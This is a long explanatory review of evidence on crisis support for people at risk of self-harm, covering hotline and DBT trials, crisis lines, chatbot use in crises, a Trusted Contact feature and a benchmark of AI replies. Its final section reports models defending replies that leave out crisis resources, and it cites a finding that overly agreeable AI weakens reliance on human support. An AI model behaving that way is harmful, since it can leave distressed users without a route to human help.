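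AlgoS provides almost no evidence on whether cards harm people with a history of attempts. Staff mistakenly gave cards to 18 repeat patients, and six of them (a third) made another attempt within six months. About four would have done so at the rate seen among repeat patients in usual care.

In *Letters, green cards, telephone calls and postcards*, Milner, Carter and colleagues pooled 12 trials of such brief contacts. People who received them were slightly less likely to harm themselves again, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.87, 0.74 to 1.04). The number of repeat episodes per person fell by about a third, but that figure comes from only three studies. Milner and colleagues concluded that services should not yet adopt these contacts widely.

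It is unclear where Ana fits. She hurt herself once, at 17, and a person answering a crisis line would not know unless she told them.

### A hotline with trained psychologists

The most favourable result comes from a trial of a hotline for people with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable emotions, relationships and self-image, and often by repeated self-harm. In *The impact of a telephone hotline on suicide attempts and self-injurious behaviors*, Buronfosse, Robin and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 315 patients at nine French centres to usual care with or without the hotline for a year. Seven psychologists answered it day and night. All had trained in dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which teaches skills for tolerating distress and managing emotions, and had practised it under supervision for at least 12 months.

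Patients with the hotline averaged 0.41 suicide attempts over the year, compared with 1.18 for patients without it. They also averaged 0.9 episodes of self-injury without suicidal intent, compared with 9.5. But almost the same share of each group made at least one attempt, 28.9% with the hotline and 30.6% without.

These averages work out to about 40 attempts by 28 people in the hotline group and about 100 attempts by 26 people in the other group. Both results can be true because the hotline may have reduced repeat attempts without noticeably changing how many people attempted suicide. Buronfosse and colleagues suggest that patients needed to experience one call before they could benefit from the hotline.

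A less hopeful explanation is that a few people with very frequent episodes happened to be in the group without the hotline. The self-injury figures support this. The standard deviation in that group was 30, about three times the average, which can happen only if some people are far above everyone else. For example, two patients with 190 episodes each could account for most of that spread and nearly half of the group's episodes. If chance had put two such patients in the hotline group instead, the result would have looked very different.

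Buronfosse and colleagues also adjusted for depression, addiction and other differences and still found a large effect. But they used Poisson regression, which in its basic form assumes that the variance of the counts roughly equals their average. For self-injury in the group without the hotline, the variance was about 95 times the average. When the assumption fails this badly, the method makes results look far more certain than they are.

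The researchers also lost touch with 41.6% of the patients. They ran what they call a per-protocol analysis, which covered only the people they could follow for the whole year. Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but the patients who remain may no longer be comparable. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, which is somewhat reassuring, but those who left the hotline group may have been the ones it hadn't helped, while those who left the other group may have been doing well.

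If the people who left the group without the hotline had attempted suicide as often as those who stayed, the 64 who left the hotline group would need to have averaged about 2.3 attempts each to cancel the whole difference between the groups. That is nearly six times the rate among those who stayed. This seems unlikely but not impossible, and a smaller imbalance could still have exaggerated the benefit.

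The result also calls for caution because patients recorded their own episodes in a daily log and knew whether they had the hotline. If the line prevented about 65% of attempts, it might be expected to reduce emergency visits too, but the two groups differed little in visits or hospital admissions. Only 34% of the hotline group said they had called. Having the line available may itself have helped, since 52% had thought about calling and 75% said its availability had helped them avoid harming themselves.

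The hotline may well have reduced repeated attempts among people who stayed in touch. A threefold reduction is probably too good to be true.

### Calls before self-harm, and a gap after it

The French psychologists borrowed their approach from dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), in which patients can phone their own therapist between sessions. Chapman (2019), in *Phone Coaching in Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, compares these calls to a hockey coach shouting advice during a game. The calls are brief and direct, and deal with the next few minutes, leaving longer-term problems for the weekly session. In one study Chapman cites, calls averaged about six minutes and only 3% lasted 20 minutes or more.

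Therapists encourage patients to call when they first notice they are struggling, well before a crisis. *Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder* explains that many of these patients find it hard to ask for help and may resort to self-harm to get it. An early call lets them practise asking in words. Chapman's patients have called with urges to lash out in anger or take revenge as well as urges to hurt themselves, so the method would suit Ben too. A coach would probably spend six minutes on how he could avoid sending the email tonight, and put off discussing the manager's character.

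Under the 24-hour rule in DBT, the therapist has no contact with a patient between sessions for 24 hours after the patient self-injures or attempts suicide. The rule is based on the worry that followed the Bristol trial, that warm attention straight after self-harm might encourage more of it. Patients can therefore reach their therapist more easily before they act than afterwards, the opposite of what the Edinburgh patients described.

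The rule is less harsh in practice than it sounds. According to The Carlat Report's *Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, someone else covers for the therapist, so the patient is never abandoned. Many clinicians don't apply the rule to adolescents, who may be less able to judge whether they need medical care. A therapist who has to speak to a patient soon after self-harm can keep the call short and practical and be no warmer than usual. Chapman also describes a patient who found phoning so embarrassing that a call after self-harm might have felt more like a punishment than a reward.

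To support the rule, Chapman cites a two-week diary study of 60 people who repeatedly injured themselves. When someone else knew about an injury, participants were more likely to injure themselves again the next day if they had received support afterwards. But people probably offer more support to someone in a worse state, and that state could itself lead to another injury, so the study doesn't show that withholding support would have helped.

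The evidence for the coaching calls is also thin. *Reviewing the availability, efficacy and clinical utility of Telepsychology* reports no randomised trials, or even before-and-after studies, of what phone calls add to DBT. It cites one study in which more frequent contact was associated with higher satisfaction and fewer dropouts. *Skills-homework completion and phone coaching as predictors of therapeutic change and outcomes* (Edwards, Kober and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 56 people who had completed a four-month programme. Among those who phoned more often and did more of their homework, urges fell more, and self-harm and drug or alcohol use were less likely in the final month. These people may have been more motivated, and the study left out everyone who had quit.

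Linehan, Korslund and colleagues (2015), in *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for High Suicide Risk*, come closest to separating the calls from the rest of the treatment. They randomly assigned 99 women with borderline personality disorder and recent self-harm to one of three programmes:

- Full DBT combined skills classes and individual therapy with calls to the therapist, including after hours.
- Individual therapy offered the same access by phone, but the therapist was not allowed to teach or coach DBT skills.
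- Skills training combined the classes with a case manager whom patients could phone only in office hours. A local crisis clinic took their calls at other times.

Suicide attempts fell by similar amounts in all three treatments. Among the women who continued to injure themselves without suicidal intent, those in individual therapy without skills classes did so significantly more often during the treatment year than those in either programme with classes. So women who had skills classes and could use an ordinary crisis clinic at night did better on this measure that year than women who could phone their own therapist but had no classes. The difference had gone by the following year.

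This suggests that what a person has learned may matter more than having a familiar therapist on call. The trial didn't test whether night-time access is necessary, because every woman in it had someone to phone. All the therapists and case managers followed the same procedure for assessing suicide risk, which may be why attempts fell equally.

Dialectical behavior therapy (DBT) as a whole has better support than any of its parts. Maxwell, Holland and colleagues (2026) combined 83 studies in *The Effectiveness of Dialectical Behavior Therapy in Reducing Self-Directed Violence and Suicidality* and found that DBT reduced self-harm, including suicide attempts. In studies with a comparison group, they found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or the use of crisis services.

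### What crisis lines achieve

Unlike a DBT therapist, the person answering a crisis line has typically never met the caller and may never speak to them again. Even so, callers tend to feel better by the end of a call. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of easily accessible services, covers nine studies of telephone crisis lines in countries including the United States, Britain, Taiwan and Lebanon. All nine found less suicidal distress after calls, although they measured it in different ways.

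Several of these studies compared callers' answers before and after the conversation. Some callers would have calmed down anyway, so these studies have the same weakness as Ana's ratings during her ten-minute exercise. A better study would be hard to run because it would require leaving the calls of some suicidal people, chosen at random, unanswered.

PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents' Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) describes a study of suicides among Americans aged 15 to 34 after the national 988 line opened in July 2022. There were 4,400 fewer suicides than expected from earlier trends, a difference of 11%. In the states that used 988 most, the difference was 18%.

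That is what one would expect if the line were saving lives, but PolicyLab acknowledges that the data can't show cause. States where people call 988 often may also have spent more on other mental health services. The estimate also depends on how many deaths there would have been without the line, which nobody can observe.

According to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), calls, texts and chats to the 988 crisis line in March 2026 were 15% higher than a year before and nearly 50% higher than two years before. But KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports that suicides, which had fallen since 2022, rose by nearly 250 in 2025. Many other things affect the national total, so this small rise doesn't show that 988 has stopped helping, but it is a reason not to credit the line with all of the earlier fall.

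Few people call helplines, which also limits any effect. Wise (2026) reports in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988, and none of the AI users in Ajmani and colleagues' survey reported contacting a helpline.

### People who call again and again

A small number of people can take up much of a service's time. Oliveira and Rizvi (2018), in *Phone coaching in Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, recorded calls and texts to therapists in a six-month programme. Four of the 35 patients who completed it made 56% of the contacts. According to Chapman, each of the four made 79 to 143 contacts, or roughly three to five a week.

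Lower income predicted more frequent contact, but severity of illness at the start and recent suicidal behaviour did not. People with less money may have had fewer other places to turn. If so, a fixed limit on calls would most affect those with the fewest alternatives.

Repeated calls can still become a problem for the caller. One of Chapman's patients phoned several times a week and always seemed to feel better afterwards. Chapman found the calls gratifying, and only later noticed feeling dread when the man's number appeared. Chapman also noticed that the man wasn't calling any less often. When they discussed it, they realised that phoning had become his main way of managing his emotions. They gradually reduced the calls while he learned other ways to cope.

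Chapman's reluctance to answer calls was the first sign that something was wrong. An assistant never dreads a message, so its developers would have to look for the pattern by checking whether someone's late-night conversations are becoming less frequent over the months.

This is one successful case of gradual limits, with a therapist who knew the patient well. Good evidence on how crisis lines should limit repeat callers is hard to find, and suddenly capping a stranger's calls would be very different from what Chapman did.

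### When help comes late, or early but unasked

Long waits for care can feel dangerous to the people waiting. For *Physical and mental illness comorbidity among individuals with frequent self-harm episodes* (2023), Sadath, Troya and colleagues interviewed 36 people in Ireland who had each been to an emergency department at least five times after harming themselves. Most had contacted mental health services when their mood was low or their urges were strong. They described delays that made both worse and led to more self-harm, and one woman's next appointment was three months away.

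Half of the 14 Edinburgh patients also complained of long waits after earlier episodes. A 20-year-old who had waited 12 weeks no longer saw the point by the time the appointment came. Others feared harming themselves again in an empty flat before anyone saw them.

These accounts can't prove that the delays caused the self-harm, because the researchers spoke only to people who had repeated it. The accounts also concern waits of weeks or months for continuing treatment, so they are little help in judging whether a ten-minute pause in a chat would hurt Ana. But they do suggest that an instant reply at night is a poor substitute for an appointment that week.

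But faster help isn't always better. After accidents and disasters, counsellors used to offer survivors psychological debriefing, usually a single session within days in which people went over what had happened and how they had felt. Randomised trials found that one session did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder, and in some trials people who were debriefed later did worse than those who were not. One possible reason is that retelling a terrible event in detail while still highly aroused strengthens the memory or interrupts a recovery already under way.

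Counsellors offered debriefing to survivors whether or not they had sought help, whereas Ana has asked for help. The trials give no reason to keep her waiting, only to avoid pressing her for every detail of the break-up tonight and to be wary of having Ben relive the meeting in which he lost his promotion.

### Who answers, what they teach and when

The Bristol card and the French hotline both offered access to a professional at any hour, so that offer alone can't explain why their results differed. In Bristol, patients reached whichever psychiatrist was on call, often a trainee. The French patients reached one of seven psychologists who specialised in their kind of difficulty and met every month to discuss hard cases. But the two trials also differed in their patients and in what they measured. If Evans and colleagues had counted episodes per person, they might have found a benefit that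 their yes-or-no measure missed.

Differences in what callers learn are a more promising explanation, because Linehan and colleagues varied this within a single trial. The French psychologists spent much of their time on skills for getting through distress. Callers can use those skills again on nights when they don't phone, whereas sympathy lasts only as long as the call. An assistant could teach some of the same skills, but it would have to start from scratch with Ana, while many DBT patients have been attending classes for months.

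The evidence on timing is the weakest, but the reasoning behind it is good. The French card told patients to call as soon as they felt tension or anxiety that might lead to self-harm. For Ana, that might have been ten in the evening, when her urge was perhaps a four and her friend was still awake. An assistant she had told about the break-up the day before could have suggested making a plan for the night then.

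An assistant should not apply the 24-hour rule to Ana if she does hurt herself. DBT therapists use the rule with patients they know, who have heard about it in advance, and a colleague covers for them during that time. An assistant that stopped replying would leave Ana injured and alone, with nobody covering. The assistant should ask whether she needs medical care, help her get it, and find out whether she is still in danger.

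## Whether instant AI support leads towards or away from human help

Crisis line staff, however skilled, can help Ana only if she contacts them. At 2 a.m. she has opened an AI assistant instead. The conversation might steady her enough to call someone, keep her company on a night when she would have called nobody, or replace a call she would otherwise have made. Researchers have often asked people why they turn to chatbots and whether it helped, but have rarely tracked whom they talked to next.

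### Why a chatbot and not a person

*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 psychology students and 276 members of the public in Belgium, all of whom had used chatbots for mental health support. The most common reason in both groups was that the chatbot is always available, chosen by 63% of the students and 70% of the public. Many also found a chatbot easier to talk to than a real person (47% and 38%). Fewer chose it because it was free or cheaper than professional help.

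These answers cover everyday worries as well as crises. Ajmani and colleagues asked specifically about crises, and 32% of their 53 respondents said they'd had no access to a professional or a peer at the time. Some of these people had a regular therapist, who presumably wasn't working at that hour. But 33% feared that other people would judge them, and 26% didn't want to burden anyone. As a group, the respondents rated friends and family as fairly available, so many seem to have had someone they could contact but felt unable to.

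In 40% of the accounts, the crisis began with trouble in a relationship or the loss of one, which can rule out the person someone would normally call. One respondent's crisis was about a boyfriend who was also their only support. Ana is in a similar position, but she still has her friend.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 202 people who had turned to AI for emotional support. All were adults who had recently had concerns about their mental health, and most already had clinical care. Their most common reason for using AI was not wanting to burden others. In one theory of suicide, the belief that others would be better off without you is a cause of the desire to die. If that theory is right, the people in most danger may also be the most reluctant to ask a friend for help.

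The two surveys probably rank the reasons differently in part because of how the researchers asked. Varadarajan and colleagues based their questions on what Reddit users had written about AI and distress. The Belgian questionnaire didn't list being a burden as an answer, and only six people wrote it in. People tend to choose from the reasons they are shown, so the list itself affects the ranking.

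*AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) covers 1,155 people at a university and a nationally representative sample of 651 adults. People who doubted AI's privacy and reliability were less likely to intend to use it, while cost did more to limit the use of therapists. But in both samples, the intention to use either one depended most on how much emotional support and personal guidance people expected from it. People who want the same thing from both could substitute one for the other, but the survey measured only intentions, so it can't show whether they do.

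### Two pictures of a chatbot in a crisis

Of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents, 79.2% said they were somewhat or extremely satisfied with what they got. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) got very different results at a German hospital. For *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, they questioned 812 patients on their first visit to a psychotherapy clinic in Essen. Of these, 245 had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Among the 197 who also answered a question about crises, 121 had used one in a personal crisis, and 82 of them (68%) said it hadn't helped.

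Much of the gap could come from who took part. Ajmani and colleagues advertised through a mental health charity for people who had used AI in a crisis, and paid them $50 for a survey that took about 45 minutes. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and found it useless has little reason to answer the advertisement. The German researchers approached every new patient for six months, so they also reached people who had tried a chatbot and given up.

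In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) excluded anyone who had used ChatGPT for support only once or twice. Of the 270 regular users who remained, only one rated it not helpful at all. People generally stop using things that don't help them, so we can learn very little from this figure about what happens when someone first tries a chatbot.

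The clinic sample has the opposite problem. Everyone in it was seeking psychotherapy or had been referred for it, so it leaves out people whose crisis passed after a good conversation with a chatbot and who never needed a clinic.

The two surveys also asked different questions. The American respondents chose their most memorable experience and rated their satisfaction with it on a five-point scale. The German respondents answered for their whole lives up to that day, choosing between "no", "yes and helpful" and "yes but not helpful". Someone who felt calmer for an hour but woke up just as desperate could truthfully answer "satisfied" in the American survey and "not helpful" in the German one. The German questionnaire also didn't define "crisis", and some patients may have been recalling versions of ChatGPT that were years old.

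The German patients rated their overall experience with chatbots at an average of 59 out of 100, so they weren't hostile to chatbots in general. Those who had found a chatbot unhelpful in a crisis gave its answers 54 for being understandable, compared with 71 among patients who had never used one in a crisis. A bad experience may have lowered all their ratings. But people in acute distress also find it harder to take in new information, and a long reply with six bullet points may be too much to read.

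The German figure is the better guide to what an ordinary patient would report, because the researchers didn't seek out people who had experiences to report. But it doesn't show how often chatbots fail in crises, and neither study measured whether anyone came to less harm.

### What people did afterwards

After talking to the AI, 60% of Ajmani and colleagues' 53 respondents took what the researchers call a positive action. 22% of respondents used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, which people can do alone. Another 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a peer, so about 20 people turned to another person for help. One respondent felt steady enough after the conversation to wait and call their regular therapist in the morning.

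That is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and someone with a regular therapist might well have called in the morning anyway. None of the 53 contacted a helpline, which may be partly because only four had turned to AI over active suicidal thoughts. Over half (52.8%) had never tried a helpline in any crisis, and a person whose partner has just been unfaithful may not think helplines are meant for them.

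The 16 experts whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed generally wanted the conversation to lead the user to another person. One of them, who runs a support group for people with OCD, thought that connecting with people is more worthwhile because it is harder than opening ChatGPT. Another suggested that the assistant ask whether the user has a place or a person to go to tomorrow. That would be a good question for Ana at about three in the morning, when it is easier to plan for the next day than to find someone to call.

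### Replacement, addition or stepping stone

AI support can affect human support in three ways, and each depends on what the person would have done without the assistant.

| Pattern | What it would mean for Ana | What the data would show |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | She would have called someone, but the chat makes it feel unnecessary. | People with an assistant turn to others less than similar people without one. |
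| Addition | She contacts the same people she would have contacted anyway, or nobody in either case. | Contact with others is the same with and without an assistant. |
| Stepping stone | The chat leads her to call someone she wouldn't have called, or to call sooner. | People with an assistant turn to others more, or earlier. |

Most of the evidence seems to show people using AI in addition to human help rather than instead of it. In Essen, patients were about equally likely to have used a chatbot whether they had never had therapy, had finished it or were still in it. But a survey taken on a single day can't show whether a patient who is in therapy and also uses ChatGPT is about to quit therapy or started it on ChatGPT's advice, and there are cases of both.

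Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed people for longer. In a six-month study, they interviewed 18 Americans who used AI for emotional support at least once a week. Some also kept diaries for four weeks and gave a final interview. For most, the chatbot filled gaps that other support had left, such as the hours when a therapist was unavailable or problems that seemed too small to bring to a friend. Many had begun with work or school tasks and drifted into personal matters without noticing.

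Several participants had stopped therapy because they couldn't afford it, not because a chatbot had replaced it. They then used the chatbot for some of what the therapist used to do. One participant who used a chatbot to talk through feelings said they would much rather have had a person.

The clearest sign in Vecchione and colleagues' paper that AI may replace human help comes from a study they cite. Ibrahim and colleagues linked sustained use of overly agreeable AI to lower satisfaction with human company, and found that people's preference for close friends and family as sources of advice weakened. That study concerned advice in general, so it gives reason to worry about repeated use in crises but doesn't measure it. The study of 18 people included only those who were already weekly users, so it missed anyone who used a chatbot once, called a friend and never needed it again.

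Better data would have to follow the same people through several episodes of acute distress. Researchers could use momentary assessment to ask people, soon after a crisis chat, what they would have done if the assistant had been unavailable, and then record whom they contacted over the next two days. People are poor judges of what they would have done, but service outages offer a check on their answers. If calls to crisis lines rise when a popular assistant goes down for an evening, some of its users were probably using it in place of a call. If calls fall, the assistant may have been directing people to the lines.

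### When people are present but don't know

The death of Sophie Rottenberg shows that counting a person's human contacts isn't enough to tell whether a chatbot is replacing human help. According to NPR, she was living with her parents, who had helped her find a therapist, while she confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and to nobody close to her. Judged by her contacts alone, she was using a chatbot in addition to plenty of human support. The people around her learned what she had been typing only months after she died in February 2025, when her best friend found a log of nearly 1,800 pages.

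ChatGPT had suggested that she seek professional help and given her the 988 number. It isn't clear whether she called. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought the chatbot should have explored why the user didn't want to tell her therapist. The user's mother believes that without ChatGPT, the people around her daughter would have learned more about her distress. That may be right, but people hid suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, as most of the Innsbruck patients did when they were in touch with someone shortly before their attempt.

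Of the 111 members of the Belgian public who were in treatment, 64% had not told their therapist about their conversations with chatbots. Researchers studying whether chatbots replace human help therefore need to ask what people disclosed as well as whom they saw. Therapists could also ask their patients about chatbots.

### Can a message change what people do next?

A simple way to keep an assistant from replacing people is to have it state its limits. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, tested this with 768 college students. Each student read a description of an imaginary university chatbot, randomly assigned to include a promise to protect the user's data, a warning that the chatbot was no substitute for professional care, both or neither.

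On a scale from 1 to 5, students' intention to seek professional help averaged 3.34 among those who saw neither the warning nor the privacy promise, 3.77 among those who saw only the warning and 3.96 among those who saw both. The privacy promise alone made almost no difference (3.39). Students who saw the warning also thought they would be less likely to rely too much on the chatbot.

The random assignment makes it fairly certain that the warning changed the students' answers. But the warning included an instruction to contact a professional if their distress became severe, and shortly afterwards the students answered a question about whether they would do so. Many may just have repeated what they had read. They were also calm, and no real chatbot was involved. The experiment is a good reason to put a clear statement of limits at the start of a conversation, but it provides almost no evidence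 about how such a statement would affect Ana.

In *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025) gave 25 people who were seeking psychotherapy an app that asked about their mood six times a day. At difficult moments, it invited them to think about what kind of support would help, showed them a list of people they had recently been in touch with, and encouraged them to contact one. After a prompt, participants asked someone for support about a third of the time. When they didn't, it was often because they lacked time or felt that nobody was available.

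The app had different rules for when to send a prompt and picked between them at random at each moment. Some prompts followed high distress, and others followed a "yes" when participants were asked whether talking to someone right now would help. Participants found the second kind better timed and more helpful, and were more likely to act on it. Part of this is unsurprising, since someone who says that talking would help is already inclined to do it. Still, it suggests that an assistant should ask Ana whether she wants to talk to someone before urging her to.

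Distress fell by only about a tenth of a standard deviation after the prompts. The study excluded people who gave the most severe answer to a screening question about suicidal thoughts, and the app's mood questions stopped at eight in the evening.

### From a phone number to a call

People rarely act on a crisis number that appears on a screen, even when they were looking for help. Every month, about 3,800 people take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. About 70% of them score in the severe range, yet fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

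Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tried to raise that share. They recruited visitors with severe suicidal thoughts who said they weren't very likely to make contact, and asked what was holding them back. The most common answer was that their problems weren't serious enough. A random half of the participants then read a short message about their obstacle, with quotations from a person who had sought help and from the helpline's counsellors. The other half read the usual general advice.

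The tailored message made no clear difference. At the end, 33.1% of those who had read it used a direct link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others. The result was compatible with the message lowering use of the link to about 26% or raising it to about 40%. People who had read the message said they were more likely to contact the helpline later, but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody knows whether they did. Jaroszewski and colleagues had earlier tried a similar exercise in Koko, a mental health app, and people who received it were more likely to report having used a crisis service. That trial relied on what people reported afterwards, whereas the Dutch researchers recorded clicks on the link.

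A third of participants in both groups used the link after saying they were unlikely to, which may be the more interesting result. Even if everyone who dropped out is counted as not using it, the share is 22%, more than twice the usual rate for the contact page. Both groups had been asked what was stopping them, and both finished on a screen with just two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". Either feature might have helped, but participants had volunteered for the study and there was no comparison group without the question or the buttons, so this is a guess that needs its own trial. An assistant could easily copy both features. Asking what makes calling hard is also central to the bridge conversation that Ajmani and colleagues recommend.

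Referrals by people often fail too. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study by Gould and colleagues of 654 callers whom American crisis line staff had referred to health care. About two weeks later, 41.9% had followed through. Another study by Gould and colleagues, included in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, found 44%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for software, because booking an appointment takes more effort than clicking a link, but they do show it would be unfair to expect an assistant to get nearly everyone to the next step when trained people get fewer than half.

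In the larger study, 77% of callers who were already in treatment followed through, compared with 26% of those who weren't. Going back to someone familiar is evidently much easier than starting with a stranger. If Ana had seen a counsellor after hurting herself at 17, messaging that counsellor might be more realistic than seeking a new referral.

The people who most need a handover to human help may want it least. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, the more serious people's mental health problems were, the less they wanted an AI to escalate a crisis. Participants who had thought about suicide in the past year also described more AI behaviour that made harm easier. Overriding their wishes may drive them to hide what they are thinking, but always deferring to them may leave them to face those thoughts alone. One way around this is to get their agreement to a handover in advance, when they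 are feeling better.

### Trusted Contact

OpenAI began rolling out a feature of this kind, Trusted Contact, in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. An adult user names another adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person has a week to accept the invitation, and the feature is inactive until they do.
2. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with them first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
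3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims for them to do this in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short notification that self-harm came up, with a request to check in. It includes no details or transcripts of the chat.

Each account can have only one contact, and OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that the feature is not an emergency service.

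This is closer to a real handover than a phone number is, because someone may reach out to the user. The human review should prevent some false alarms, but it takes time. Most of the Innsbruck patients went from decision to attempt within ten minutes, so for people like them the notification would come too late. It could still arrive during a severe spell that lasts one to three hours, if the contact is awake. The second step happens immediately and may matter more, since it gives the user a reason to write to someone and the words to do it.

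None of this works for people who have never heard of the feature. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Rhitu Chatterjee asked an editor and several other ChatGPT users, and none of them had been told about it. When a colleague opened a new account, ChatGPT didn't mention it during setup either. Asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested that the feature might belong to another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

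The middle of a crisis is the worst time to suggest the feature. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, would offer it to every user before any emergency. In focus groups, people with experience of suicidal thoughts also told Whiteside's organisation that they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Whiteside found the steps simple when she tried them, but thought they might be harder to follow if she were very upset.

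Even a well-advertised version would probably miss many of the people it is for. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant to sign up. Wilcox points out that a user can switch to another account, and that it could hurt if the chosen person declined the invitation. She would like a trained person to be able to join the conversation. That would spare the user from starting again with someone new, but it would require enough trained people to be available at all hours.

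Trusted Contact can't help Ana tonight unless she has already set it up, because her friend would have to wake up and accept the invitation first. The assistant can still help her write to her friend now, and suggest after breakfast that they set it up together. Ben has no use for Trusted Contact, since it responds only to self-harm. If he wants somebody to read his email before he sends it, he will have to ask them himself.

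## How AI models respond to highly distressed users

Trusted Contact can help only if ChatGPT detects that a user is in danger, and even then the user first reads the model's own reply. Researchers test such replies with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of example conversations scored the same way for every model. In recent tests, models rarely write anything harmful to a person in crisis, but they are much worse at suggesting something useful for the person to do. Hardly any tests cover what happens as a user gets angrier or more frightened.

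### A benchmark built with clinicians

In October 2026, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues) scored 25 models on 718 invented conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others.

Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria that a good reply should meet. There are 6,901 criteria in all, and each has a weight from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation. A reply either meets a criterion or doesn't. Its score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. An invented rubric for Ana's first message might look like this:

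| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether she is thinking about suicide | 20 | Yes |
| Gives a crisis line she can contact now | 15 | No |
| Suggests a way to get through the next few minutes | 10 | Yes |
| Makes clear that it is not a clinician | 5 | No |

This reply earns 30 of the 50 points, or 60%. A reply that met every criterion except the question about suicide would also earn 30 points, so two replies with the same score can differ on the most important criterion.

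Three AI models judged every reply, and the majority decided whether it met each criterion. To check these judges, three clinicians marked replies to 75 of the conversations. The AI panel's agreement with the clinicians averaged 0.73, compared with 0.64 among the clinicians themselves, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. All three AI judges were also among the models under test, but Rein and colleagues found no sign that they favoured models from their own companies. A panel of three other judges was stricter but ranked the models almost identically.

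The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, satisfied 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model satisfied 71.4%. The clinicians' reference answers scored 98.7%. Muse Spark 1.2 met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, while the median model did so in 2.3%.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

The overall scores hide large differences between kinds of criteria:

| What the criteria check | Median model | Best model |
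|---|---|---|
| Avoids shaming or lecturing the user | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Shows compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognises the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Points to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offers steps to reduce distress (de-escalation) | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Says it is no substitute for professional care | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Most models are good at holding back. The weak result on de-escalation matters more for Ana, because a kind and harmless reply may still leave her with nothing to do about the urge. Rein and colleagues based the 46.0% on whether models offered the steps that the clinicians wanted. They could not measure changes in distress because the users were fictional.

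The low figure for disclaimers is less worrying because an AI model drafted the rubrics from a template that required a disclaimer criterion in each one, and clinicians reduced these criteria to about 5% of the total weight.

In 35.3% of the benchmark conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, its final reply missed at least one resource step that the clinicians had asked for, such as naming a particular crisis service. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model still pointed the user to some human help in 94.5% of them, and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. In the remaining 5.5%, the model offered no route to another person. If the sample is typical, that is about 2% of all the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis.

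The scoring rule also makes the gap look larger because it counts only the final reply. In 21% of the sampled conversations with several messages, the model had suggested human help earlier and did not repeat it. If an assistant gives Ana a crisis line number in its first reply, she says she won't call, and its third and final reply helps her write to her friend, it could lose points for leaving out the number, though repeating it might only annoy her.

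A second test, by Bentley and colleagues, found a similar weakness. According to Rein and colleagues, it covered ten general-purpose models and used different conversations, criteria and judges from the first. The models were best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care. The tests' scores aren't comparable because their scales differ, but the similar findings suggest that the weakness is real and not a product of one rubric.

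Lack of ability doesn't seem to be the main cause. In a follow-up experiment, Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own replies that had failed a criterion, next to a reply that met it. When told the criterion, the models nearly always picked the reply that met it. But when asked only which reply was better, they mostly chose their own. Failures of this kind made up 85% of the weight the models had lost.

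When the missing item was a resource, 39.4% of the models' written explanations justified leaving it out. Some of these justifications may be reasonable, since a good listener might also wait before suggesting a service. The preference was also partly about style, as models chose the alternative 10.4% of the time when it was the clinicians' reference answer and 34.0% when another model had written it. A company that wants more de-escalation probably has to change what its model treats as a good reply, through training and instructions.

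### Reply length and drafted rubrics

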